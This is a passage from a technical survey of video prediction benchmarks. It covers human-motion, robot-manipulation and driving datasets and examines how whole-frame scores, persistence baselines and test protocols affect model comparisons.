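Tan and colleagues made three disrupted versions of Moving MNIST. In the first, each input frame has a 20% chance of being missing. The second adds random noise to the speed of each digit, and the third covers part of the input frames with a black square 24 pixels wide. The table gives the squared error summed over a frame's 4,096 pixels, so an error of 22 is equivalent to predicting white instead of black for 22 pixels.

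| Model | Normal clips | Missing frames | Irregular speeds | Black square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvLSTM | 29.80 | 32.73 | 49.03 | 31.34 |
| PredRNN | 23.97 | 46.05 | 59.18 | 46.04 |
| PredRNN++ | 22.06 | 53.89 | 40.85 | 51.76 |
| SimVP | 32.15 | 34.92 | 48.41 | 34.73 |
| SimVPv2 | 26.69 | 28.63 | 44.74 | 28.83 |
| TAU | 24.60 | 26.77 | 43.37 | 26.87 |

PredRNN++ is the best of the six on normal clips and the worst when frames are missing. Its error rises by 144%, while TAU's rises by 9%. On average only two of the ten context frames are lost, and the other eight are enough to work out the motion, so the extra error comes from how the models use their input.

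Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to recurrence. In their view, recurrent models depend too heavily on the step from one frame to the next, while models that take in all the frames at once can work around a gap. But ConvLSTM is also recurrent, and its error rises by only 10% in their table. The weakness may instead be specific to PredRNN and PredRNN++, which both have a second memory that passes between layers as well as from frame to frame, though the experiment doesn't isolate that feature.

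Irregular speeds raise every model's error, by between 51% (SimVP) and 147% (PredRNN). Some of this increase is unavoidable because no model can predict random changes of speed. PredRNN++ is again the best of the six models on this test, so its poor results elsewhere do not mean that it is fragile in general.

### KTH

KTH, released in 2004 for research on action recognition, consists of 599 greyscale videos of 25 people walking, jogging, running, boxing, waving and clapping in four settings. Researchers usually divide the videos into 2,391 clips of about four seconds each. The camera is fixed, and the videos have 25 frames per second at 160 by 120 pixels. For video prediction, researchers generally shrink the frames to 128 by 128 or 64 by 64.

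At that frame rate, PredBench's horizon of 10 frames lasts 0.4 seconds, and OpenSTL's horizons of 20 and 40 frames last 0.8 and 1.6 seconds. Many papers train models to predict 10 frames and test them on more. *Exploring Spatial-Temporal Multi-Frequency Analysis for High-Fidelity and Temporal-Consistency Video Prediction* (2020) does this with test horizons of 20 and 40 frames and the common split of 16 people for training and 9 for testing. Papers on probabilistic models often use 20 people for training, 5 for testing and a horizon of 30 frames. Their scores are not comparable with those from the first split.

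The motion is regular, and walking is especially repetitive. Even so, Denton and Fergus found that their deterministic network often put limbs in the wrong place, although its frames looked plausible. Some clips are much less predictable because the person walks into view only after the context frames, so a model has to predict when and where someone will appear and what they will be doing. *Stochastic Latent Residual Video Prediction* shows one such clip, in which even the best of SVG's 100 samples contained no moving person. The paper's own model produced one, at different times and speeds in different samples.

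### Human3.6M

Human3.6M contains 3.6 million body poses, recorded indoors by motion capture, with video from four fixed cameras. Eleven professional actors perform everyday activities such as eating, greeting and holding a discussion. Researchers usually train on subjects 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8 and test on subjects 9 and 11. Compared with KTH, the backgrounds vary less and the person always stays in the frame.

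The usual task is to predict four frames from the previous four, with 73,404 sequences for training and 8,582 for testing. In PredBench, all eleven deterministic models have nearly the same SSIM on this task, between 0.9806 and 0.9837, but their FVD ranges from 97 to 246. The models with the lowest and highest FVD, PhyDNet and MAU, are both recurrent and have SSIMs of 0.9806 and 0.9810.

PSNR separates the models somewhat better. It ranges from 32.98 to 34.11 dB, so the worst model has about 30% more squared error than the best.

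The narrow range of SSIM scores also depends on the protocol. In *MotionRNN* (2021), the recurrent model PredRNN has an SSIM of 0.781 on Human3.6M, and adding the paper's motion module raises it to 0.846. PredBench reports 0.9824 for the same basic model. *Stochastic Latent Residual Video Prediction* uses a much longer task, predicting 45 frames (7.2 seconds at 6.25 frames per second) from 8, and its model has an SSIM of 0.9074.

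### How a still background raises the score

Suppose a person covers 5% of the frame and a model reproduces the rest perfectly. If SSIM over the person is 0.60, the whole-frame average is about 0.98. Raising SSIM over the person to 0.70, a clear improvement, would raise the average only to 0.985. On these assumptions, the whole range of SSIM scores among PredBench's deterministic models on Human3.6M corresponds to a difference of about 0.06 over the person.

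If a model predicts the background perfectly, its PSNR over the whole frame is 13 dB higher than its PSNR over the person. The differences between models stay the same, but the scores make the predictions of the person look far better than they are.

Real models also make small errors in the background, and these can matter as much as errors in the person. In the invented example below, pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the true background does not change.

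| Prediction | Mean squared error, person (5%) | Mean squared error, background (95%) | Whole frame | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trained model | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.00039 | 34.1 dB |
| The last frame repeated | 0.006 | 0 | 0.00030 | 35.2 dB |

The repeated frame scores more than 1 dB higher than the model's prediction, although its error over the person is 50% larger. The model's background is off by less than 4 grey levels out of 255, which few viewers would notice, but the background covers nineteen times as many pixels as the person.

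*High Fidelity Video Prediction with Large Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) tested the persistence baseline on Human3.6M, where it clearly beat every trained model on the frame-by-frame scores. The paper concludes that such scores are unreliable when much of the video doesn't move. *Anti-aliasing Predictive Coding Network for Future Video Frame Prediction* (2023) also argues that most methods get accurate pixels on Human3.6M just by copying the background. PredBench omits the persistence baseline, so an SSIM of 0.98 there may be no better than repeating the fourth frame.

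Repeating the last frame is a weaker baseline on KTH. In *Decomposing Motion and Content for Natural Video Sequence Prediction* (2017), it did reasonably well there, but the paper's network, MCnet, did better. On UCF-101, where the backgrounds are more complicated and the camera often moves, repeating the last frame beat MCnet overall because it scores extremely well on clips with very little motion.

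Human evaluation can have the same problem. *Learning to Generate Long-term Future via Hierarchical Prediction* (2017) collected 2,203 comparisons from 71 online raters on Human3.6M. For actions in which the actor hardly moved, a nearly frozen prediction could look much more realistic than the output of the paper's network. The paper took each test clip from the exact middle of a recording to ensure some motion, but reporting the persistence baseline beside every model would help more.

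### Predicting pixels and predicting poses

Many papers that test on Human3.6M use its motion-capture data to forecast the positions or angles of the body's joints, rather than predicting images. A pose of 32 joints in three dimensions has 96 numbers, while a Human3.6M frame in PredBench has 196,608.

The usual score for positions is the mean per-joint position error. For J joints, with true positions pⱼ and predicted positions p̂ⱼ:

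MPJPE = (1/J) Σⱼ ‖p̂ⱼ − pⱼ‖

The error is an average distance in millimetres, and the background has no effect on it. *Human Motion Prediction via Test-domain-aware Adaptation with Easily-available Human Motions* (2025) reports errors of roughly 40 to 135 mm in its longer-term tests, so the differences between activities are easy to see and interpret. A pose model can also predict much further ahead when the motion repeats. *History Repeats Itself* (2020) generated up to 16 seconds of walking and reports that people found it hard to distinguish from real motion.

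A pose leaves out clothing, light and any object the person is holding, so a low joint error does not mean a model could draw the scene. But pose errors also affect pixel accuracy. *Learning to Generate Long-term Future via Hierarchical Prediction* first predicts a person's pose and then draws the frame to match. Its PSNR was highest when the drawing network received the true future pose instead of the predicted one, and the gap was large on Human3.6M. Much of the pixel error therefore came from not knowing how the actor would move. A pose score measures this error separately from the drawing mistakes that are also included in a whole-frame score.

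### What researchers still use these datasets for

New papers still report results on all three. *Autoregression-free video prediction using diffusion model for mitigating error propagation* (2025) tests a diffusion model on KTH at 64 by 64 pixels, with horizons of 20 and 30 frames. *Benefits of Feature Extraction and Temporal Sequence Analysis for Video Frame Prediction* (Sánchez Velázquez, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compares six combinations of networks on Moving MNIST, KTH and UCF-101, using only 599 sequences from each, and finds KTH the easiest. This may be partly because KTH's backgrounds are plain and still, and the scores are averaged over the whole frame.

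*Learning Video Dynamics with Predictive Differentiable Rendering* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a module to TAU that redraws each predicted frame as a sum of several hundred soft, coloured ellipses. This reduces LPIPS by 29.0% on KTH and 21.2% on Human3.6M. These percentages are more informative than a change in SSIM because a well-copied background contributes almost nothing to LPIPS. But the new model also trains on a mixture of absolute error and SSIM, whereas TAU's main training loss is squared error, which favours blur, so the headline comparison does not separate the effect of the ellipses from that of the new loss.

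These datasets are still convenient for developing models. Tang and colleagues needed one graphics processor to train on KTH and four for Human3.6M, so a research group can try many designs with little computing power. Moving MNIST's rules are also known exactly, so researchers can find faults in a model by removing frames, altering speeds or randomising bounces. But a high rank on these datasets is weak evidence of how well a model will do on larger ones, as Wang and colleagues found in PredBench.

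## What do the robot manipulation datasets test?

BAIR, RoboNet and BridgeData show robot arms pushing, lifting and moving objects. A model has to predict where the arm will go and what will happen to the things it touches. Unlike KTH and Human3.6M, these datasets record the commands that moved the arm, and a tester can choose whether to give them to the model.

### How researchers collected the clips

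Ebert, Finn and colleagues collected the BAIR data for *Self-Supervised Visual Planning with Temporal Skip Connections* (2017). The data contain 44,000 sequences of 30 steps, in which a single Sawyer robot arm makes random pushing motions at a table of objects. Its commands moved the gripper horizontally and could also lift it off the table for a few steps. Nobody demonstrated a task, because the aim was for robots to learn from data they could gather with little supervision. A video prediction model trained on the clips helped the robot plan its pushes.

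*RoboNet* (Dasari, Ebert and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to seven types of robot, with about 162,000 sequences, 113 camera set-ups and hundreds of objects. The commands are again mostly random. Random motion often pushes objects but rarely picks them up, so for much of the data Dasari and colleagues made the gripper close automatically near the table and reopen if it had grasped nothing. The Sawyer and a Google robot supply about three-quarters of the sequences, and the Kuka arm supplies about 1%.

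*Bridge Data* (Ebert, Yang and colleagues, 2021) records a low-cost WidowX robot arm doing household tasks, such as putting a sweet potato in a pot, mostly in toy kitchens and at toy sinks. People steered the arm with a virtual reality controller. *BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023) greatly enlarged the collection. People demonstrated 84% of the new version, and a scripted pick-and-place program, which often fails, produced the rest.

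| Dataset | Sequences | Robots | Settings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIR | 44,000 | One Sawyer arm | A table-top | Random pushing |
| RoboNet | 162,000 | Seven types | Tables and bins in several labs | Random pushing, some grasping |
| BridgeData, first version | 7,200 | WidowX arm | 10 kitchens and sinks | 71 tasks demonstrated by people |
| BridgeData V2 | 60,096 | WidowX arm | 24 kitchens, sinks, table-tops and others | 13 skills, such as stacking, folding and wiping |

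PredBench cites BridgeData V2, but its description (just over 7,000 demonstrations, 71 tasks and 10 scenes) matches the first version.

When commands are random, a model can't tell from the scene what the arm will do next. In a demonstration, a gripper that approaches a cup will usually grasp it, so a model can often guess the outcome from the picture alone. It can therefore score well on demonstrations while making little use of the commands it receives. Walke and colleagues reduced this problem in BridgeData V2 by letting people perform any feasible task in a scene. Random data avoids the problem but contains few complex interactions, as Dasari and colleagues acknowledge.

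### Two frames in, ten frames out

In PredBench, models receive two frames and predict the next ten on all three datasets. Two frames show only the arm's latest movement. On RoboNet, that movement is a poor predictor of the next one, because most of the robots stopped completely after every command and then received a new random one.

PredBench's BridgeData test set has 3,971 videos, but its BAIR and RoboNet test sets have only 256 each, which is few for a dataset as varied as RoboNet. If the RoboNet test set had the same mix of robots as the full dataset, only about three of its videos would show the Kuka arm. A model's average score on this set is therefore almost useless for judging how well it predicts videos of the rarer robots.

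Other papers use different protocols. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *iVideoGPT*, follow a common alternative for BAIR, in which models predict 15 frames from one context frame. For RoboNet, they predict ten frames from two and also give the model the robot's commands. Image size also affects results, with iVideoGPT's PSNR on RoboNet falling from 27.8 dB at 64 by 64 pixels to 23.8 dB at 256 by 256.

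### With and without the robot's commands

Without the commands, no model can predict where a randomly moving arm will go, so better modelling can improve pixel accuracy only up to a point. PredBench's results fit this explanation. Ten of its eleven deterministic models score within 0.5 dB of each other on BAIR (20.63 to 21.10 dB). The same ten span 2.4 dB on BridgeData, where purposeful motion may give a good model more to learn, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

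When the model receives the arm's commands, most of the uncertainty about the arm disappears, so the test is mainly whether the model can predict the consequences of a known action. It still has to turn each command into the right movement in the image, and objects should move only when something pushes or carries them.

Wu and colleagues ran both tests on BAIR with iVideoGPT, a model that converts frames into discrete tokens and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts text. They first trained it without commands on 1.4 million clips of robots and human hands, then adapted it to BAIR.

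| iVideoGPT on BAIR | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FVD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without commands | 20.4 | 0.823 | 0.095 | 75.0 |
| With commands | 24.5 | 0.902 | 0.050 | 60.8 |

The gain of 4.1 dB means that the squared error fell by about 60%, so not knowing the arm's path accounted for more of iVideoGPT's pixel error than everything else combined. The gain is also larger than the 3.5 dB gap between the best and worst of the three models whose PSNR Wu and colleagues list for the test without commands (20.4 and 16.9 dB).

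FVD improved by only 19%, probably because it barely penalizes a plausible arm movement in the wrong direction. Another model, MAGVIT, has an FVD of 62.0 without commands, almost equal to iVideoGPT's 60.8 with them. A ranking that mixed the two tests would make the models look almost equally good, although iVideoGPT had far more information.

The commands also reduce the amount of training data needed. After adaptation on 1,000 BAIR clips with commands, iVideoGPT had an FVD of 82.3, a little worse than the 75.0 it had after training on all of the roughly 43,000 clips without commands.

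On RoboNet, a model that is given the robot's commands has to work out from the context which way "forward" points in the picture. This is because the commands describe movement relative to the robot's base, and the camera's position varies and is not given. Model size also matters. Dasari and colleagues found that models of up to 75 million parameters could not fit even their training clips well. Increasing a different model from 200 million to 500 million parameters cut its average error per pixel from 0.104 to 0.085.

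### Do the objects respond correctly?

A model given the robot's commands can achieve a much higher PSNR just by drawing the arm in the right place, so a higher score does not prove that it has learned contact. The original BAIR experiments give more direct evidence. Ebert and colleagues trained their model on different amounts of data and examined its predictions for a push. With 5% of the 44,000 sequences, the predicted arm passed through the objects. With 30%, the predicted arm moved the object, but the object's predicted position was much less certain than with the full dataset. In that example, the model needed far more data to learn what the arm does to an object than to learn how the arm moves.

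Objects can also disappear behind the arm. An earlier model predicted each frame by moving pixels from the previous one, so when the arm passed in front of an object, it overwrote the object's pixels. The model then predicted that the hidden object would move with the arm. Ebert and colleagues' model could also copy pixels from the first frame, so a stationary object could reappear in its original place. Its predictions were still very uncertain when the arm pushed one object into another.

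Mistakes like these can have little effect on a whole-frame score. Suppose a BAIR frame contains a 6-by-6-pixel object whose brightness differs from the table's by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The arm pushes it 2 pixels sideways, but the model leaves it where it was. The prediction is wrong at 24 of the frame's 4,096 pixels. If the PSNR would otherwise have been 24.5 dB, the mistake lowers it by 0.3 dB to 24.2 dB, a small change compared with the 4.1 dB that iVideoGPT gained from the commands. Averaging over clips in which the arm touches nothing makes the effect even smaller.

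### New scenes and new tasks

PredBench also tests whether models trained on BridgeData can handle scenes and tasks not in their training data. The three test groups have about 1,000 sequences each. The table gives the results for TAU, which has the best PSNR and FVD on the ordinary test.

| Test clips | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FVD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
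| Ordinary test set | 22.79 | 0.1402 | 370 |
| Known scene, new task | 22.27 | 0.1109 | 484 |
| New scene, known task | 17.49 | 0.1646 | 569 |
| New scene, new task | 18.36 | 0.1722 | 571 |

TAU's PSNR barely drops on a new task in a known scene, but it drops by more than 5 dB on a known task in a new scene. All twelve models show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models often capture the scene's context but struggle to learn the task's dynamics, such as how the arm and objects move.

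The results support the claim that accuracy depends heavily on a familiar scene, but they give much weaker support to the claim about dynamics. If the models had failed to learn how arms and objects move, PSNR might be expected to fall on a new task, yet it hardly did. The models may have learned movements that carry over between tasks, or they may have predicted movement badly on both familiar and new tasks, with little effect on PSNR because they predicted the familiar background well. Whole-frame scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

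A more basic problem is that each group contains only one combination of scene and task. The new task in a known scene is lifting a bowl in a kitchen, the known task in a new scene is turning a lever at a sink, and the new task in a new scene is flipping a cup at a sink. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the particular clips, for example how much of the picture moves or how close the camera is.

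Some results suggest that this happened. All twelve models have a higher PSNR on the cup clips than on the lever clips, even though both the task and the scene are new in the cup clips. TAU's LPIPS is better on the bowl clips than on the ordinary test set, which suggests that the bowl clips are easy. The FVD results also differ from the PSNR results. For five of the models, including ConvLSTM and MCVD, FVD is worse on the new task in the known scene than on the known task in the new scene.

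A stronger test would pair each of many scenes with each of many tasks, and report the persistence baseline (the score from repeating the last frame) for each group. If that baseline were also 5 dB lower on the lever clips, most of TAU's drop would come from the clips being harder. Scoring the arm and object separately from the background would show which the models had trouble predicting.

### Scoring only the parts that move

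To score one region of a frame, a tester makes a mask m, with mᵢ = 1 for pixels inside the region and 0 for those outside. The mean squared error then covers only the masked pixels:

MSE_mask = Σᵢ mᵢ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σᵢ mᵢ

*AcrossVAM1.0* (Zhang and Wu, 2026) tests video prediction on clips in the style of DROID, a large robot dataset, with ten types of robot. Models receive four frames and a written instruction, then predict five frames. The test has 92 clips. The benchmark supplies masks of the robot, its arm and its gripper, and its masked PSNR score measures pixel error in a slightly enlarged region around the moving foreground.

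Zhang and Wu's model predicts how the robot's parts will move and uses that prediction to generate new frames. A final step keeps the generated frame where the model predicts it will help and copies the last context frame elsewhere.

| Prediction | PSNR, whole frame | PSNR, moving region | LPIPS, whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last context frame repeated | 19.97 | 11.89 | 0.122 |
| Newly drawn frames | 19.93 | 13.23 | 0.138 |
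| New drawing combined with the last frame | 20.57 | 12.87 | 0.130 |

For the repeated frame, the squared error is about six times as large in the moving region as over the whole picture. The model's newly generated frames score no better than the repeated frame on whole-frame PSNR, but their squared error in the moving region is about 27% lower. The model was predicting motion, but small errors in the background cancelled out the benefit in the whole-frame score.

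The final step raises whole-frame PSNR by 0.64 dB but lowers it in the moving region by 0.36 dB. A researcher who reported only the whole-frame score would miss that decline. The repeated frame still has the best LPIPS of the three, so a single score isn't enough to judge whether the model beats persistence.

The supplied masks show the robot but not the objects it handles, so masked scoring can miss a mistake in predicting a cup, even when a model predicts the arm accurately. The test is also small, and Zhang and Wu had not yet retrained other published models on the same clips. Their model predicted the paths of the Franka and WidowX arms better than persistence did, but those of the Sawyer and Mobile ALOHA robots worse. Masking the handled object separately and counting the clips in which it moves would test contact more directly.

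### DROID, AgiBot World and RoboTwin

Researchers training large models now often use bigger and more varied datasets. *DROID* (2024) presents 76,000 demonstrations, or 350 hours of robot activity, from 564 scenes in 52 buildings. According to *The Matrix* (2024), a paper on video generation, all 13 institutions used the same equipment: a Franka arm, two adjustable stereo cameras and a third on the robot's wrist. DROID therefore has far more varied scenes than BAIR, but only one type of robot. *The Matrix* trains a video model on a selection of DROID's less complex scenes, giving it the gripper's position for each frame.

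AgiBot World is larger still. The *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a robot control model, describes the dataset as having more than a million sequences from over 100 mobile humanoid robots of the same type. The sequences span 217 tasks in 106 scenes, and some of the robots have jointed hands instead of simple grippers. The clips can be used to test how well models predict motions that a single arm pushing objects around a table never produces.

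RoboTwin is simulated. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) cites it as a benchmark for two-armed robots that uses digital twins, or virtual counterparts of real things. Its second version also generates data with heavily randomized scenes. Unlike a recording, a simulator can run several actions from the same starting point, so researchers can check whether a model correctly predicts how the outcomes differ.

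Larger datasets still have the older problems. People operating a robot often pause, which favours the persistence baseline. *MolmoAct2* (2026), which presents a robot control model, filters the idle stretches out of DROID and keeps 74,604 episodes, all successful, with 17.8 million frames. Successes alone may suit a model that learns to act by imitation, but a prediction model also needs to learn what happens when a grasp fails.

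The newer collections often include written instructions, which Hou and colleagues count as high-level actions. An instruction gives a model much less information than a motor command, since "pick up the cup" doesn't specify the path or timing. A model may also make little use of the instruction. When Zhang and Wu gave their model instructions from the wrong clips, its error in predicting the robot's path rose by only about 3%. Testers could apply the same check to motor commands by swapping them between clips and measuring how much the predictions worsen.

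In *WorldFlow*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train one model on data from all three collections, along with other robot and human videos. Given a single image, an instruction and a set of points on an object, the model predicts the next three seconds of video and the path of each point in three dimensions. The score for the paths is average displacement error. Like the joint error for human poses, it averages the distances between predicted and reference positions, in this case over the points on the object and all predicted frames. Unlike a mask of the robot, it directly measures whether the object went to the right place. On Lu and colleagues' own set of household clips, the model's average error was 6 cm, less than half that of the best outside method. The last stage of its training used other clips from the same collection, which probably helped. The reference paths come from tracking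 software and may contain errors. Lu and colleagues claim the lowest error only among "non-static methods", which excludes predicting that the object stays where it is.

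## What do the driving datasets test?

KITTI, Caltech Pedestrian, Cityscapes and nuScenes contain video from cameras mounted on cars. When the car is moving, nearly every pixel changes, even on an empty road, whereas most of the picture usually stays still in the human motion and robot clips. A model has to predict how the whole scene will shift as well as what other road users will do.

### What changes when the camera moves

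Wu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Future Video Synthesis with Object Motion Prediction*, name two main causes of change between frames: the camera's own motion and the motion of objects. The effect of the first follows from geometry. Suppose a stationary point lies a distance Z ahead and appears x pixels from the centre of the picture. If the car drives straight towards the centre of the view for a distance d, the point moves to:

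x′ = x · Z / (Z − d)

To predict the next frame of a driving video well, a model needs some estimate of the car's speed and of the distance to everything in view, and it has to get both from the context frames. At 36 km/h, a car covers 1 metre between frames recorded ten times a second. A point 40 pixels from the centre of the picture and 10 metres ahead then moves outwards by 4.4 pixels, while a point at the same place in the picture but 50 metres ahead moves by only 0.8 pixels.

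In *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*, Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2016) found signs that their network, PredNet, used motion. When they gave it frames in scrambled order, it produced blurry pictures that mostly resembled the previous frame. They also trained PredNet on about seven hours of mostly highway video and fitted a linear formula to estimate the steering angle from the network's internal state. With only 1,000 labelled examples, the formula explained 74% of the variation in the angle, so learning to predict frames had taught the network something about how the car was moving.

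Other road users usually cover a small part of the picture, so they have little effect on a whole-frame score. The best PSNR on KITTI in PredBench is TAU's 17.59 dB, which corresponds to a squared error of about 357 summed over one colour channel of a frame. If the model left out a pedestrian 4 pixels wide and 10 pixels high who differed from the background by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error would rise by 3.6 and PSNR would fall by about 0.04 dB. A slightly better prediction of the trees and buildings would offset that loss.

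Wu, Gao and colleagues' model shifts the background with one network and gives each moving object a separate path. They compared it with a version that predicts the shift of every pixel with a single network. The separate paths raised MS-SSIM (SSIM computed at several image scales) from 0.659 to 0.674 after ten frames on Cityscapes. The gain was larger after five frames on KITTI, from 0.522 to 0.608, but that test used only four video sequences.

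Camera motion also brings new things into view. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and the car turns 20 degrees in a second, about a third of the final frame shows something that was out of view at the start. Passing cars uncover the road behind them, and distant buildings show more detail as they get closer. A model cannot produce any of this by shifting pixels from earlier frames. Lotter and colleagues found that PredNet extended the textures of sky and trees into new areas. Wu, Gao and colleagues use separate networks to fill the gaps.

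A gap can be filled in many plausible ways, so it matters here too whether a model predicts a blurry average or a sharp guess. On nuScenes, the diffusion model MCVD has an FVD of 107, and the next best of PredBench's twelve models has 712. But MCVD's PSNR is 4.8 dB below the best. Some of the uncertainty is about whether the car will turn, and models that receive steering commands can avoid that part.

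### The four datasets

| Dataset | Where filmed | Frames per second | Original width × height | Amount of video | Common tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | 10 | 1242 × 375 | About 41,000 frames in the usual training set | 10 to 10, 4 to 5 |
| Caltech Pedestrian | Los Angeles | 30, usually reduced to 10 | 640 × 480 | About 41,000 test frames after the reduction | 10 to 1, 10 to 10 |
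| Cityscapes | 50 cities | 16 or 17 (sources differ) | 2048 × 1024 | 2,975 training clips of 30 frames | 2 to 5, 4 to 10 |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 12 | 1600 × 900 | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds | 10 to 10 |

The horizons are hard to compare because the frame rates differ. PredBench's five frames on Cityscapes last about 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 36 km/h travels 3 metres. Its ten frames on KITTI last one second, during which the same car travels 10 metres. By then, a point that began 20 metres ahead and 40 pixels from the centre has reached the edge of a frame 160 pixels wide. The larger motion probably explains part of why TAU's PSNR is lower on KITTI (17.59 dB) than on Cityscapes (28.10 dB).

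KITTI also seems harder over the same length of time. Wu, Gao and colleagues predicted about half a second on both datasets, which took ten frames on Cityscapes and five on KITTI. Their LPIPS was 0.233 on Cityscapes and 0.305 on KITTI. They partly attribute the difficulty to KITTI's larger motion between frames, which makes it hard to match pixels across a long gap.

In PredBench's Cityscapes results, SimVPv2 and PredRNNv2 have identical values for all four scores (0.8572, 25.99, 0.2846 and 1462). The two networks are quite different, so this is almost certainly a copying error, and SimVPv2's real performance on Cityscapes is unclear.

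### Training on KITTI and testing on Caltech

Researchers often train a model on KITTI and test it only on Caltech. Lotter and colleagues began this practice to check that PredNet had learned something robust. KITTI's camera sits on the roof of a car in Germany, and Caltech's sits on a dashboard in Los Angeles, so a network could not do well by memorising one city or camera position. Lotter and colleagues reduced Caltech's frame rate to match KITTI's and cropped both datasets to the same shape. PredNet's SSIM on Caltech was 0.884, compared with 0.762 for repeating the last frame.

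Many later papers kept the two datasets and had models predict one frame from the previous ten. *PreCNet* (Straka, Svoboda and Hoffmann, 2020) collected published scores for this task. Repeating the last frame gave an SSIM of 0.779, and the trained models ranged from 0.881 to 0.929. Tan and colleagues ran 23 models on the same task for OpenSTL, and 19 scored above 0.92. ConvLSTM, from 2015, scored 0.9345, and the best model scored 0.9462.

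The SSIM scores are so close together that they give little indication of which model is better. PredRNN++ ranked fifth of the 23 on SSIM but second worst on LPIPS. The prediction horizon is also only a tenth of a second, too short for a pedestrian to move much.

### Is Caltech too easy?

Wang and colleagues call Caltech "relatively simplistic" and reject the common practice of training on KITTI and testing on Caltech. Their evidence is that models often score better on Caltech than on test clips from the dataset they trained on. The table gives their 10-to-10 results for TAU.

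| Trained on | Tested on | SSIM (higher is better) | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FVD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.6127 | 17.59 | 0.4679 | 954 |
| KITTI | Caltech | 0.7879 | 21.21 | 0.2763 | 455 |
| nuScenes | nuScenes | 0.8111 | 24.98 | 0.3156 | 727 |
| nuScenes | Caltech | 0.7937 | 21.57 | 0.2626 | 381 |
| nuScenes | KITTI | 0.5705 | 15.85 | 0.4781 | 931 |

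All twelve models trained on KITTI have better SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS on Caltech than on KITTI, and nine also have better FVD.

For models trained on nuScenes, whether Caltech is easier than nuScenes depends on the score. Eleven of the twelve models have better LPIPS and FVD on Caltech, but all twelve have worse SSIM and PSNR. MCVD does worse on all four scores. TAU's PSNR falls by 3.4 dB, so its squared error more than doubles.

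The last two rows of the table give a cleaner comparison because the model trained on neither test dataset. TAU's PSNR is 5.7 dB higher on Caltech than on KITTI, and the other models also do better on Caltech. Caltech is clearly easier than KITTI, but much of the difference may be because KITTI is unusually hard. *Predictive Coding Based Multiscale Network with Encoder-Decoder LSTM for Video Prediction* (2022) also reports much poorer scores on KITTI than on Caltech, and cites KITTI's larger changes between frames as a reason.

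Differences in clip preparation may have widened the gap. Wang and colleagues removed static clips from KITTI but describe no such step for Caltech. If Caltech still contains clips from a car waiting at a light, they would raise its average score. Scoring a baseline that repeats the last frame on each dataset would show how much this matters.

Caltech is an easy dataset, but it is still useful at the longer horizon because it separates good models from bad ones well. Among the eleven deterministic models trained on KITTI, PSNR ranges from 17.8 to 21.2 dB on Caltech but only from 15.9 to 17.6 dB on KITTI. The models rank in almost the same order on both test sets, with TAU first and no model moving by more than two places. The weakness of the customary test therefore seems to come at least as much from predicting only one frame ahead as from the Caltech videos.

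### Does more training data help?

PredBench has 31,269 training sequences from nuScenes and 9,209 from KITTI. Wang and colleagues report that models trained on nuScenes "universally outperform" those trained on KITTI when tested on Caltech, and conclude that a larger training set improves generalisation.

Their own table has exceptions. Training on KITTI gives the better score in eight of the 48 comparisons (twelve models, four scores each). Training on nuScenes instead improves PSNR for every model, but it worsens LPIPS and FVD for E3D-LSTM, PhyDNet and SimVP, FVD for MAU and, slightly, SSIM for MCVD. PhyDNet's FVD rises from 419 to 676, a difference too large to dismiss.

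The two datasets also differ in their cities, cameras and frame rates, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of dataset size. On test clips from KITTI, eleven of the twelve models achieve a better PSNR when trained on the smaller KITTI training set. Training on videos similar to the test videos can evidently matter more than training on three times as many videos.

Straka and colleagues separated the two factors better. They trained one network, PreCNet, on KITTI and on two subsets of the much larger driving dataset BDD100K, one about the size of KITTI and the other about fifty times as large. They tested every version on Caltech, predicting one frame from ten input frames.

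| Training data | Frames | Mean squared error | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41,000 | 0.00205 | 28.4 | 0.929 |
| BDD100K, small subset | 41,000 | 0.00201 | 28.6 | 0.926 |
| BDD100K, large subset | 2 million | 0.00167 | 29.4 | 0.938 |

At equal size, the choice of dataset made hardly any difference. The 0.2 dB gap is smaller than the spread Straka and colleagues found when they repeated the KITTI training ten times, with results from 28.1 to 28.4 dB. Training on the larger subset cut the squared error by 17% compared with the smaller one. PreCNet also trained ten times as long on the larger subset, but longer training on the smaller one would probably not have helped, because the model had already begun to overfit.

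More training data helps, but only modestly. A fifty-fold increase raised PreCNet's PSNR by 0.8 dB, while another network, RC-GAN, had a slightly lower squared error (0.00161) after training on KITTI alone. In PredBench, switching from KITTI to nuScenes, a threefold increase in data, raised PSNR on Caltech by 2.0 dB for PredRNN++ and 0.4 dB for TAU. The extra data seems unlikely to explain all of PredRNN++'s gain. PredRNN++ had the worst FVD of all twelve models on KITTI's own test clips, so its training on KITTI may have gone badly.

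### Scoring future segmentation and depth

Another approach is to score what a predicted frame shows instead of its colours. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel to a class, such as road, car or person. A tester runs a segmentation network on the predicted frame and compares the result with labels for the real one. For each class, the score is intersection over union:

IoU = correct pixels / (correct pixels + missed pixels + false pixels)

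IoU has the same formula as CSI, the score for rain radar. The mean over all classes, mIoU, weights the person class the same as the road class, however few pixels people cover. If a model misses half of the pixels that belong to people, the IoU for that class cannot exceed 50%. With 19 classes and perfect predictions elsewhere, mIoU falls by at least 2.6 points.

Depth works similarly. A network estimates the distance d̂ to each of the N pixels in the predicted frame, and the tester compares it with a reference distance d:

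Absolute relative error = (1/N) Σ |d̂ − d| / d

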